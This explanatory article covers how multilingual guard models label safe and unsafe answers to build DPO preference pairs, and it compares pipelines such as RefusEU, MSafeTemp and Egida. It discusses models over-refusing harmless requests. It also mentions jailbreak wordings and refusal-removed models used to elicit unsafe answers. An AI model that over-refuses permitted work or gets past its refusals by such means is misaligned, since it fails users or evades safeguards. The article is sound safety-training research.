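# Multilingual guard models as automatic labellers of safety preference data

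## What is a guard model, and why is it used to label preference data?

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that marks a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Companies first used guard models as filters around chatbots, to block risky requests and harmful answers. People who build training data now also use them to decide which of two answers to the same question a language model should learn to prefer. Human annotators used to make that decision, but very few are available in most of the world's languages.

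Suppose a user asks in Hindi, *Padosi ka Wi-Fi password kaise hack karun?* ("How do I hack my neighbour's Wi-Fi password?"). One possible answer, also in Hindi, declines to help and suggests asking the neighbour. Another names a piece of software and lists the steps for running it. A careful Hindi speaker would label the question unsafe, the refusal safe and the list of steps unsafe. A developer can then use the two answers as a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one marked chosen (here, the refusal) and the other marked rejected (the list of steps).

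### From preference pairs to a trained model

A common way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-reward answers. The reward model typically uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

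DPO removes the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. Suppose a developer wants the model that earns the most reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a starting model. That ideal model has a known form: it gives each answer the starting model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

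The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma \big( \beta\, h(x, y_w) - \beta\, h(x, y_l) \big), \qquad h(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $N$ is the number of pairs over which the loss is averaged, and $h$ is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. For each pair, we calculate how much likelier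 the chosen response has become since training began, subtract the same quantity for the rejected response, and train the model to make the difference large.

For the Hindi pair with $\beta$ at 0.1, both ratios are 1 before training, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the hacking steps by 5, the difference inside the brackets becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it, and here the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the two labels were swapped, so that the hacking steps counted as chosen, the weight for the same trained model would be 0.73. The loss has no term for whether a label is true, so a mislabelled pair gets the most weight when the model already orders the two responses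 correctly.

In the original method, people supply the preferences. A guard model replaces them in that step, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For example, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used two guards to screen refusals and compliant answers in 12 European languages.

### What goes into a guard and what comes out

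Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes an input with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. Because the verdict is a single token, a builder can also use its probability as a score and choose a threshold.

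The instruction specifies whether the guard model judges the user's message or the assistant's, so the prompt and the response get separate labels. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, which is unsafe. The Wi-Fi question with a refusal is the opposite case, an unsafe question with a safe answer. If a dataset builder used the prompt label for the responses, the refusal and the hacking steps would get the same label and could not form a preference pair.

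*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guard model that also labels whether a response is a refusal. The paper's example is the question "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. One model might mistake this for a question about violence and refuse, while another gives the right command. Both responses are harmless, so a separate refusal label is needed to tell them apart.

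*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model of the same name for Hindi and 16 other languages. It outputs a prompt label, a response label, a refusal label, and the harm categories of the prompt and the response, all at once. For the Wi-Fi question with the list of steps, the right output would be an unsafe request, an unsafe response, no refusal, and a category such as non-violent crime for both texts. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced the two-way verdict with three levels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", in a guard that supports 119 languages and dialects.

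### Other kinds of labeller

Toxicity classifiers, which predate guard models, are small models that score a text for qualities such as rudeness or threat. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known, Perspective API, as having been the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. It will go out of service after December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Inan and colleagues objected that such tools apply one fixed policy and do not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the assistant. Toxicity classifiers can also miss harmful text that is polite, such as instructions for hacking a router. Kumar and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 86% of the toxic texts in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, but only 2% of the unsafe texts in Salad-Data, a safety dataset.

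A general language model can also act as a judge if given written instructions. Rao and colleagues audited 500 of GPT-4's labels and found that they matched the majority vote of human annotators on 95% of refusal labels, 92% of prompt labels and 82% of response labels. Preference pairs depend on the response labels, where agreement was lowest. Human annotators also agreed with each other less about response harm than about refusal. On the project's test set, their Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. Some apparent labelling errors therefore reflect disagreement among the people who set the standard. The finished WildGuard model was better than GPT-4 at detecting harmful responses on one English test and worse at detecting refusals, and it cost less in both cases.

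Some recent guards take a written policy as input. A traditional classifier never sees the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the text as input and reasons about how the policy applies, so a builder could rewrite the rules for India without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that this method can be slow and use a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Llama Guard falls between the two designs because it takes category descriptions as input but was trained on a single company's taxonomy. A fixed taxonomy can transfer badly to other rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen guard with four billion parameters on DynaBench, which measures compliance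 with custom rules, and it caught under 2% of violations. Qwen had not built the guard for that task, but most guards were not built for a particular community's rules either.

### Measuring a guard's errors

A guard can pass an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Suppose Hindi speakers find 40 of 100 responses unsafe and the other 60 safe, and two guards then label the same 100.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
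|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged (of 40) | 28 | 36 |
| Unsafe responses passed (of 40) | 12 | 4 |
| Safe responses flagged (of 60) | 2 | 14 |
| Safe responses passed (of 60) | 58 | 46 |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 23% |
| Precision | 93% | 72% |
| F1 | 80% | 80% |

Recall is the share of truly unsafe responses that the guard flags, 28 of 40 for guard A, and the miss rate is the share it fails to flag, 12 of 40. The false-positive rate is the share of truly safe responses that the guard flags, 2 of 60. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe, 28 of 30. F1, the score most guard papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$.

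Both guards have an F1 score of 80%, but guard A passes three times as many unsafe answers as guard B, and guard B flags seven times as many harmless ones as guard A. In a preference pair, guard A's mistakes can put hacking steps in the chosen slot, while guard B's can put a useful answer in the rejected slot and so teach the model to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A builder can't tell from F1 alone which kind of mistake to expect.

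Real guards differ in the same way. Feng and colleagues tested two sizes of DynaGuard, a guard that takes user-written rules. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%, but the smaller model had 66% recall and 68% precision, while the larger had 73% recall and 62% precision.

F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe responses in the test set. If only 10 of 100 responses are unsafe, and guard B's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it flags 9 unsafe responses and 21 safe ones. Its F1 then drops to 45%.

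The settings a guard model's builder provides also affect its labels. Qwen lets users count "controversial" texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, an English test of prompt labels, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another such test, it scores 68.9% and 82.8%. Qwen's published average uses the better mode for each test. Someone labelling a million new responses can't choose the mode this way, because they have no correct labels to check the results against.

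### Why builders turn to guards

An obvious reason to label preference data with a guard model is that it costs less than human annotation. *RealGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 generates about three tokens per judgement. *SEA-Guard* (2026) gives a wage of 18 US dollars an hour for annotators of Southeast Asian languages. At that rate, 100,000 labels in one language would cost 30,000 dollars if each item took a minute and had only one annotator. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani generated more than 100,000 candidate prompts for each of their languages. Projects on this scale therefore use people for spot checks. Kumar and colleagues had 1.91 million training examples and, citing their budget, asked people to check 50 items per language.

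Labelling can also harm the people who do it. According to GIZ (2026), the German development agency, repeated exposure to violent or abusive material contributes to anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* describes women in India who label such material for AI companies. A guard model spares people most of this reading, though people still had to label the examples it was trained on.

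Native-speaking annotators are also hard to find. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) write in *How I Aligned Your Model* that recruiting native speakers for sensitive work is "costly and slow". *SEA-Guard* lists 32 native-speaking annotators, of whom two spoke Thai and two Filipino. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the researchers did all the annotation for several African languages themselves.

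Existing datasets cannot fill the gap because so few cover languages other than English. An earlier survey found that 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies that covered other languages. Of the 37 datasets with a stated size, 28 held fewer than 100,000 examples and two held more than a million. The datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. About 90% included at least one language from the best-resourced class, while about 8% included one from the class with almost no digital text. Hindi was among the ten most frequent languages after English, while Burmese and Tagalog each appeared once. Most of this data is for testing, and in 86% of the studies the researchers only evaluated existing models. Only four studies relied on human evaluation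 alone, which the reviewers attributed to the cost and complexity of multilingual annotation.

That review searched the literature in May 2025 and excluded papers about a single language, so its counts are incomplete. Neuwinger and colleagues have since released a corpus of more than a million prompts. Both that corpus and PolyGuard's 1.91 million examples, which the review covers, come largely from translating the same English dataset. Text has become easier to get, but judgements by native speakers are still hard to get. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) name insufficient native-language preference data among the causes of weak safety in these languages.

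None of this would justify using a guard whose labels were poor. *Lost in Localization* (2025) cites studies in which language models' labels approximate human judgements at much lower cost. Its own pipeline for four languages of Singapore still used human checks, after first selecting the models that agreed best with people. The evidence seems to show that a guard's labels can be good enough, but that someone has to check them in each language where the guard is used.

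### Where a labeller can fail

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that guards are now advertised as covering 17 to 119 languages, but that their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data. This data may not reflect how people use each language. For example, a guard trained mainly on Hindi translated from English may perform poorly on text written the way people in Delhi type.

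Even with good data, the guard can misclassify a response. It might flag the polite refusal because it contains the word "hack", or pass the list of steps because the tone is friendly and the slang is unfamiliar.

Correct labels can still produce a bad preference pair, because a rule has to turn them into "chosen" and "rejected". The rule must also cover cases where both answers are safe or neither is. For example, if a Hindi speaker asks how to kill a Python process, and one answer gives the correct command while the other refuses, both answers are safe. A rule that always prefers refusals would mark the correct command as rejected.

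## How are safe and unsafe labels turned into preference pairs?

A guard judges each answer on its own, but DPO needs a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. If the guard labels one answer to the Wi-Fi question safe and the other unsafe, the safe answer becomes the preferred one. If both answers get the same label, the labels don't show which is better, and the builder has to drop the prompt, collect more answers or choose between them some other way. The builder also needs to know whether the question is harmful, because a refusal is usually the better answer to a harmful question and the worse answer to a harmless one. A wrong prompt label can therefore reverse a pair even when both response labels are right.

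Unsafe answers are also hard to get, because most chat models have had safety training and refuse. When collecting examples for its guard, the Qwen team had base models, which have learned only to continue text, write the unsafe responses. Builders of preference pairs have used other sources, including a model altered to stop refusing and the unsafe answers that the model being trained occasionally gives. The source affects how much the pairs depend on the guard's labels. In some pipelines the builder knows in advance which answer should be chosen and uses the guard only to check it, while in others the label alone determines whether an answer is chosen or rejected.

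### RefusEU: two guards as a filter

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They combined 14 crime categories, based on Llama Guard's taxonomy, with 10 styles of attack, such as youth slang, spelling mistakes or a false claim of authority. Given a category, a specific crime and a style, a language model wrote a question asking how to commit the crime. The team machine-translated the Polish categories, styles and instructions from an earlier project, but the model wrote the questions directly in each language.

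The share of unsafe questions depended heavily on which model wrote them. In a pilot with 500 questions per language, 97% of Mistral-Small-24B's Polish questions were unsafe, compared with 39% of Llama-3.1-70B's. In Czech, the shares were 62% and 34%. A pipeline like this one can therefore run short of unsafe questions in some languages before any guard has rejected a response.

The team also compared three labellers on the questions: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard-Qwen (a version of PolyGuard built on a Qwen model) and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI. Their labels were identical in more than 90% of cases. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because the team had designed the questions to be unsafe. Two labellers that each flagged a random 95% of the questions would also agree about 90% of the time. The team therefore calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement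 expected by chance. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini were the most consistent with each other, while Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard-Qwen showed clear discrepancies. Because of these discrepancies, the team required both guards to agree on a question.

The pipeline then ran as follows.

1. The team kept a question only if both guards labelled it unsafe. It also dropped questions in the wrong language, using fastText, a small classifier that identifies the language of a text.
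2. Llama-3.1-70B answered each remaining question under an instruction to decline, explain why the request was harmful and describe the possible consequences.
3. A model with its refusals removed answered the same question. The language filter then checked both answers.
4. The team kept the pair if both guards labelled the refusal safe and at least one guard labelled the compliant answer unsafe. The refusal became the chosen response and the compliant answer the rejected one.

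For example, one Slovenian question asks how to fill in a false insurance claim. The chosen answer refuses and points out that the claim would be false. The rejected answer begins by saying there are several ways to do it.

More than 100,000 candidate questions yielded over 4,000 pairs per language, so about 4% of the candidates ended up in a pair. The team set aside 1,400 pairs per language for testing and kept 2,889 for training. The training pairs cover the categories unevenly. Each language has 350 pairs on violent crimes and 350 on indiscriminate weapons such as chemical weapons, but 48 on hate and 35 on suicide and self-harm. Disagreement between the guards may have contributed to this, since the first step discards any question on which they disagree. The generator may also have written fewer usable questions in those categories.

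In this design, the instructions to the answering models already determined which answer would be chosen, and the guards could only discard a pair. A pair would be fully reversed only if the refusing model wrote something harmful, the other model wrote something harmless, and the guards misclassified both answers. A much more likely error is a pair whose chosen answer is a proper refusal but whose rejected answer is not actually dangerous.

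### What "both" and "at least one" do to errors

A refusal is kept if neither guard flags it, and a compliant answer is kept if either guard does. Both rules treat a response as unsafe when at least one guard flags it. The rule for prompts is less strict and treats a prompt as unsafe only when both guards flag it.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the miss rates of the two guards and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false-positive rates. If the guards make their errors independently, the combined rates are

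$$\text{either flags:} \quad m = m_1 m_2, \qquad f = 1 - (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

$$\text{both flag:} \quad m = 1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2), \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Guards A and B from the earlier example, which had the same F1 and very different errors, would give these results:

| | Guard A | Guard B | Unsafe if either flags | Unsafe only if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% | 3% | 37% |
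| False-positive rate | 3% | 23% | 26% | 1% |

For prompts, it makes sense to keep only those that both guards label unsafe. RefusEU always puts a refusal in the chosen slot, so any harmless question that gets through would teach the model to over-refuse, and this rule lets through only about 1% of them. It also discards 37% of the harmful questions, but a builder with 100,000 candidates would still have enough. The discarded harmful questions are those that at least one guard fails to flag, so slang that one guard misses will be rare in the training data.

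The combined labeller is again cautious with refusals, because a harmful text can become the chosen response only if both guards fail to flag it. The labeller also discards about a quarter of the good refusals, perhaps because they mention the crime in the request, but replacements are easy to write.

For compliant answers, the same strict rule keeps 97% of the truly unsafe ones as rejected responses, but also 26% of the harmless ones. In one German question in RefusEU, a supposed colonel of the federal police demands to know how the model gave fraudulent financial advice. The rejected answer opens by thanking the colonel for the inquiry and remarking that such matters need careful handling. A model can play along like this without giving any dangerous information, and a flag from one guard is enough to keep the answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues link the rule to their manual check, in which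 the reviewer found between 57 and 96 of every 100 rejected answers dangerous, depending on the language. With guards like A and B, requiring both to flag the compliant answer would remove nearly all the harmless answers, but also about a third of the truly unsafe ones.

These figures assume independent errors, which is probably too optimistic. If guard B misses only answers that guard A also misses, the "either" rule misses 10% of unsafe answers, the same as guard B alone, so adding guard A catches no more of them. Guards trained on similar translations of English data could well miss the same unsafe answers, so a second guard may help less in Latvian than calculated here.

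### MSafeTemp: pairs from the model's own answers

Neuwinger and colleagues gave their labeller more to decide. The training prompts in their dataset, MSafeTemp, cover 44 languages and were made from harmful English prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to develop WildGuard. A language model replaces the harmful words in each prompt with placeholders, translates the rest, and fills the placeholders with harmful or harmless terms. For example, the template "How do I get into [place] without a key?" could be filled with "my neighbour's flat" or "my own car". The harmful versions keep the English prompt's label, and a judge model checks the finished texts. Every prompt therefore has a label before any model answers it.

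The team first fine-tuned each model on ready-made refusals and helpful answers. It then applied DPO to on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the fine-tuned model itself. The model wrote three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It also wrote one refusal when directly instructed to refuse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model from OpenAI, labelled every answer. The team used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, the related guard that reads a written policy, only to judge the trained models.

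The pairing rule depends on the prompt label:

- On a harmful prompt, the model must have produced both a refusal of its own accord and an unsafe answer. The refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one.
- On a benign prompt, a helpful answer becomes the chosen response and a refusal the rejected one. If the model didn't refuse of its own accord, the instructed refusal takes the rejected slot.

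If the model refuses the Wi-Fi question twice and lists the hacking steps once, a refusal becomes the chosen response and the hacking steps become the rejected one. If it refuses all three times, the prompt produces no pair. If it correctly answers the question about killing a Python process both times, a correct answer becomes the chosen response and the instructed refusal becomes the rejected one. Both of these responses are safe, so ranking them depends on the prompt label and a labeller that can recognise refusals.

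The rule for harmful prompts favours questions on which the model wavers. If each answer is unsafe with probability $p$ and otherwise a refusal, and the three answers are independent, the probability of getting at least one of each is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

The chance of getting a preference pair is 75% when the model complies half the time, but only 9% when it complies 3% of the time and 14% when it complies 95% of the time. The model most needs correction on questions it almost always answers unsafely, but this rule would usually produce no pair for them because the instructed refusal can't serve as the chosen response. In practice, the opposite case was far more common. Neuwinger and colleagues report that most harmful prompts gave no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied, and they decided against borrowing unsafe answers from another model.

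For the Swiss open model Apertus, the result was 58,272 pairs, of which 53,184 (91%) had benign prompts and 5,088 had harmful ones. Of the harmful prompt pairs, 354 included local references, such as a local group or institution. Benign prompts yield more pairs because the instructed refusal is always available, so one helpful answer is enough to complete a pair. Of the benign pairs, 14,909 came from short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain". The team added these because its safety data would otherwise have matched short requests almost entirely with refusals, and a model might have learned to refuse anything brief.

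In on-policy pairs, the rejected answer to a harmful prompt is one the model itself wrote, so making it less likely changes the model's behaviour directly. But the labeller's errors matter more than in RefusEU, because no instruction to the answering model determines in advance which answer in a harmful pair is preferred. No second labeller can overrule GPT-OSS-120B, so if it mistakes one of three refusals for an unsafe answer, it creates a pair of two refusals. If it mislabels both a refusal and an unsafe answer, it can reverse the pair.

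A mistaken prompt label would be worse still, because if a harmful prompt is labelled benign, the rule can mark the answer that helps as chosen and the refusal as rejected. This is a real possibility, since the safety experts who reviewed a sample of the prompts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Neuwinger and colleagues also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Standard DPO uses only the gap between the two answers, but the extra term also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, even when it was chosen by mistake.

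### Egida: the model's own failures and other models' refusals

An earlier English project took the rejected answers from the model in training but the chosen ones from elsewhere. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) introduced Egida, a dataset built from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public datasets. Each request was rewritten with 20 kinds of jailbreak, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. Together with the plain requests, this gave 61,830 prompts. The jailbreaks solved the problem of finding unsafe answers, because models that refuse a plain request often answer a disguised one.

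The team ran the training part of the dataset through four models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model's unsafe answers became the rejected responses in a separate dataset for that model, so models that gave more unsafe answers got more training pairs. The number of unsafe answers per model ranged from 2,153 to 6,410.

To produce the chosen responses, the team told two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, to answer the plain version of each request as safely as possible. Llama Guard 3 then labelled the replies. If both were safe, the team took Mistral's, because Phi often wrote little more than "I cannot help with that". Preferring Mistral's fuller answers made the guard's filtering more important, since 21% of Mistral's answers were unsafe in an evaluation on the plain requests, compared with 1% of Phi's. The team also reviewed the safe answers themselves, which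 is feasible for about 3,000 requests in English but much harder across 44 languages.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues write only that the unsafe answers "are selected" and do not name the selector. Llama Guard 3 is the most likely candidate, since they used it both to filter the safe answers and to score the trained models, and their human raters agreed with it about 78% of the time. If it did make the selection, each unsafe answer it missed only meant one fewer pair, but each harmless answer it flagged went into the training data as a rejected response.

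The team used the same safe answer for the plain request and all its jailbroken versions. A prompt that asks for a poem or LaTeX code may therefore have a rejected answer in that format and a chosen answer in ordinary prose from a different model. DPO cannot separate safety from these other differences, so the trained model may partly learn to prefer Mistral's style. RefusEU's chosen and rejected answers also come from different models, so it has a milder form of the same problem. These differences are smaller when both answers come from the same model, as with MSafeTemp's harmful prompts.

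Egida also has no benign prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding them because every mixture they tried made the trained models less safe. Neuwinger and colleagues, however, made 91% of their pairs benign to limit over-refusal. Whichever approach a builder follows, they have to check the trained model for both unsafe responses and over-refusal.

Other researchers now use these pairs without their labelling history. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a paper on selecting data for safety training, includes the Egida pairs made for Qwen-2.5-7B and describes them as the work of strong teacher models such as Qwen-2.5-7B. In Egida, Qwen-2.5-7B was the model being trained, and it wrote the rejected answers. The *DOG-DPO* collection also contains pairs in which human annotators decided by consensus which response was safer. Once such datasets are merged, the DPO loss treats human judgements and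 automatic labels alike. If someone trains a different model on the Qwen pairs, the rejected answers are not that model's own mistakes.

### Comparing two answers, or writing both to order

Some builders have a model compare responses directly instead of labelling each one separately. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. The model Command R+ then wrote variations on 100 of these prompts per language, half of them harmful anywhere and half harmful mainly in a particular culture. Command R+ and a second multilingual model, Aya 23 35B, answered every prompt, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answer. This produced 5,457 safety training examples in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

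Comparing two answers with GPT-4 discards fewer prompts than labelling each answer with a guard, because GPT-4 can choose one even when both are safe or both are unsafe. But the answer it chooses may be unsafe. If both answers explain how to get into the neighbour's network, GPT-4 could choose the better explanation. A guard would label both unsafe, and a builder following the RefusEU rule would discard them.

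Preferences can also depend on qualities other than safety. Aakanksha and colleagues used the same method for ordinary prompts, with GPT-4 comparing a machine-translated answer to one that Command R+ had written directly in the language. GPT-4 preferred the direct answer 80% of the time in Spanish but only 43% of the time in Hindi. Those prompts weren't about safety, so the difference probably reflects how well each system wrote in each language. Writing quality could also decide a safety pair if one model writes Hindi much better than the other.

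One model can also write both answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used this method to create pairs for comparing DPO and similar methods with its own. For each query in XSafety, a multilingual safety benchmark, GPT-4o wrote a safe and helpful "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer that followed the harmful request, both in the language of the query. The labels come from the instructions, so they are only reliable if GPT-4o followed them. If GPT-4o softened the harmful answer in some language, that answer would still be labelled "rejected", and only a separate check by a guard model or a person would reveal the problem.

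The table sets the pipelines side by side, from the oldest to the most recent.

| Pipeline | Languages | Labeller | Pairing rule | Source of chosen answer | Source of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya safety pairs (2024) | 6 | GPT-4 | The answer GPT-4 prefers is chosen | Command R+ or Aya 23 35B | The other of these two models |
| Egida (2025) | English | Llama Guard 3 for safe answers; selector of unsafe answers not named | Another model's safe answer beats the trained model's unsafe one | Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small | The model in training |
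| GPT-4o pairs for XSafety (2026) | Those of XSafety | None; the writing instruction sets the labels | The answer written as safe beats the one written as harmful | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| RefusEU (2026) | 12 European languages | Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard-Qwen | Both guards call the prompt unsafe and the refusal safe; at least one calls the compliant answer unsafe | Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to refuse | A model with its refusals removed |
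| MSafeTemp (2026) | 44 | GPT-OSS-120B | Harmful prompt: refusal beats unsafe answer. Benign prompt: helpful answer beats refusal | The model in training | The model in training, instructed to refuse if a benign prompt drew no refusal |

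## What were multilingual guard models trained on, and who labelled that data?

Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard-Qwen, the two guards used for RefusEU, were trained to reproduce existing labels of text as safe or unsafe. For most multilingual guards, other language models produced many of these labels, often for English text. A guard's classification of a Hindi answer can therefore depend on judgements made only about text in other languages.

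Builders have three ways to make a guard work outside English. They can translate labelled English examples and give each translation the original's label, called an inherited label. They can have larger models label new text in the target language. Or they can train on a few languages and rely on transfer, the tendency of a multilingual model to apply in one language what it learned in another. Most guards combine at least two of these methods.

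### PolyGuard: English labels copied into 16 languages

PolyGuard's training set, PolyGuardMix, has about 1.91 million rows in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. About 1.47 million rows come from translating the English dataset WildGuardMix. The other 0.43 million are real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chats between people and language models.

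Many of these rows can't help a guard learn to judge responses because they don't contain one. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained their own guard on PolyGuardMix and found that 830,180 of the dataset's 1,910,372 rows have no response. The other 1,080,192 rows amount to about 64,000 per language if they are spread evenly. About 24% of the responses the team used were labelled unsafe, so there may be about 15,000 unsafe responses per language to learn from.

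Kumar and colleagues first had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each assign harm categories to the English text. When the two disagreed, the team used the existing safe and unsafe labels in WildGuardMix and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B, to decide. The third model tended to find harm, so the final labels contain more violations than either of the first two models found. The WildGuardMix labels came mostly from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators less often on responses than on prompts in the WildGuard team's audit. The team then copied the final English labels to the translations, so each wrong English label produces 17 wrong rows.

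The real conversations didn't need translation, but GPT-4o alone labelled them. The team left out Llama Guard 3 because it performs poorly on multilingual text, a weakness that also matters to anyone who uses it to filter preference pairs in 12 languages. Sex crimes and sexual content are the most common harm categories in the real conversations, while non-violent crimes and hate are the most common in WildGuardMix. PolyGuard was therefore trained on some text that people typed themselves, but a hacking question like the Wi-Fi example is more likely to be a translation in its training data.

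### How good were the translations?

The team translated the training data with two open models, using TowerInstruct for the nine languages it handles well and NLLB for the other seven. Long texts were split into chunks, translated separately and rejoined. To compare the two models, the team translated 1,725 English test conversations and asked GPT-4o to grade the output. In French, GPT-4o rated 87% of TowerInstruct's prompts entirely correct, but only 28% of its responses. Most of the other French responses had a few errors, and about 5% were bad, compared with 10% in Chinese. Responses matter more than prompts for preference pairs, and they tend to be longer, which leaves more room for translation errors.

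This step can fail badly, as it did for Hindi, which TowerInstruct does not support. GPT-4o graded 1,718 of TowerInstruct's 1,725 Hindi responses as bad. The team used NLLB instead, which had 28 bad responses. Copying labels takes no account of translation quality, so it would have produced just as complete a Hindi dataset from TowerInstruct's output.

People also rated 50 items in each language, with three annotators per item. The average rating was 81 on a scale from 0 to 100, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. These ratings probably overstate the quality of the training data, because the sample was balanced between training and test items, and GPT-4o had translated the test items more carefully, by criticising and revising its own drafts.

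The same annotators labelled the English original and the translation as safe or harmful. The two majority verdicts nearly always matched, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Japanese was lowest, at 0.76. This is decent evidence that translation usually preserves a label, but even if no labels changed among 50 items, the true rate of change could be close to 6%. The annotators also disagreed a good deal with each other about what was harmful, and their alpha did not exceed 0.48 in any language.

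A separate check in Polish suggests that better translations do not necessarily come with better labels. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, had one annotator read 130 training items. Some came from PolyGuardMix and the rest from the team's own translation of WildGuardMix, which kept the original safe and unsafe labels. The annotator rated 91% of the PolyGuardMix items as highly fluent, compared with 69% of the others. Yet the PolyGuardMix labels agreed less with the annotator's own (F1 of 81%, against 89% for the others). With one annotator and so few items, the gap could be chance, but the check gives no sign that the extra labelling of PolyGuardMix by Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B improved on the original labels.

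It is also unclear whether bad translations do much damage to the finished guard. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from the training data, the Qwen-based version of PolyGuard got worse on most tests and the Ministral-based version got better. They suggest that training on clumsy text may help with test sets that are also full of it. If so, the benefit might not carry over to the fluent answers from modern language models that a guard has to label in a preference dataset.

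### How an inherited label goes wrong

An inherited label is only right if the translation is as harmful as the original, and translation can soften the harm. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do I pick a lock?", which became "How do I open the lock?" when translated into Hindi and back. The first question was labelled unsafe and the second safe. If the Hindi version keeps the English label, the guard is trained on a harmless question marked unsafe and becomes more likely to flag other harmless Hindi text.

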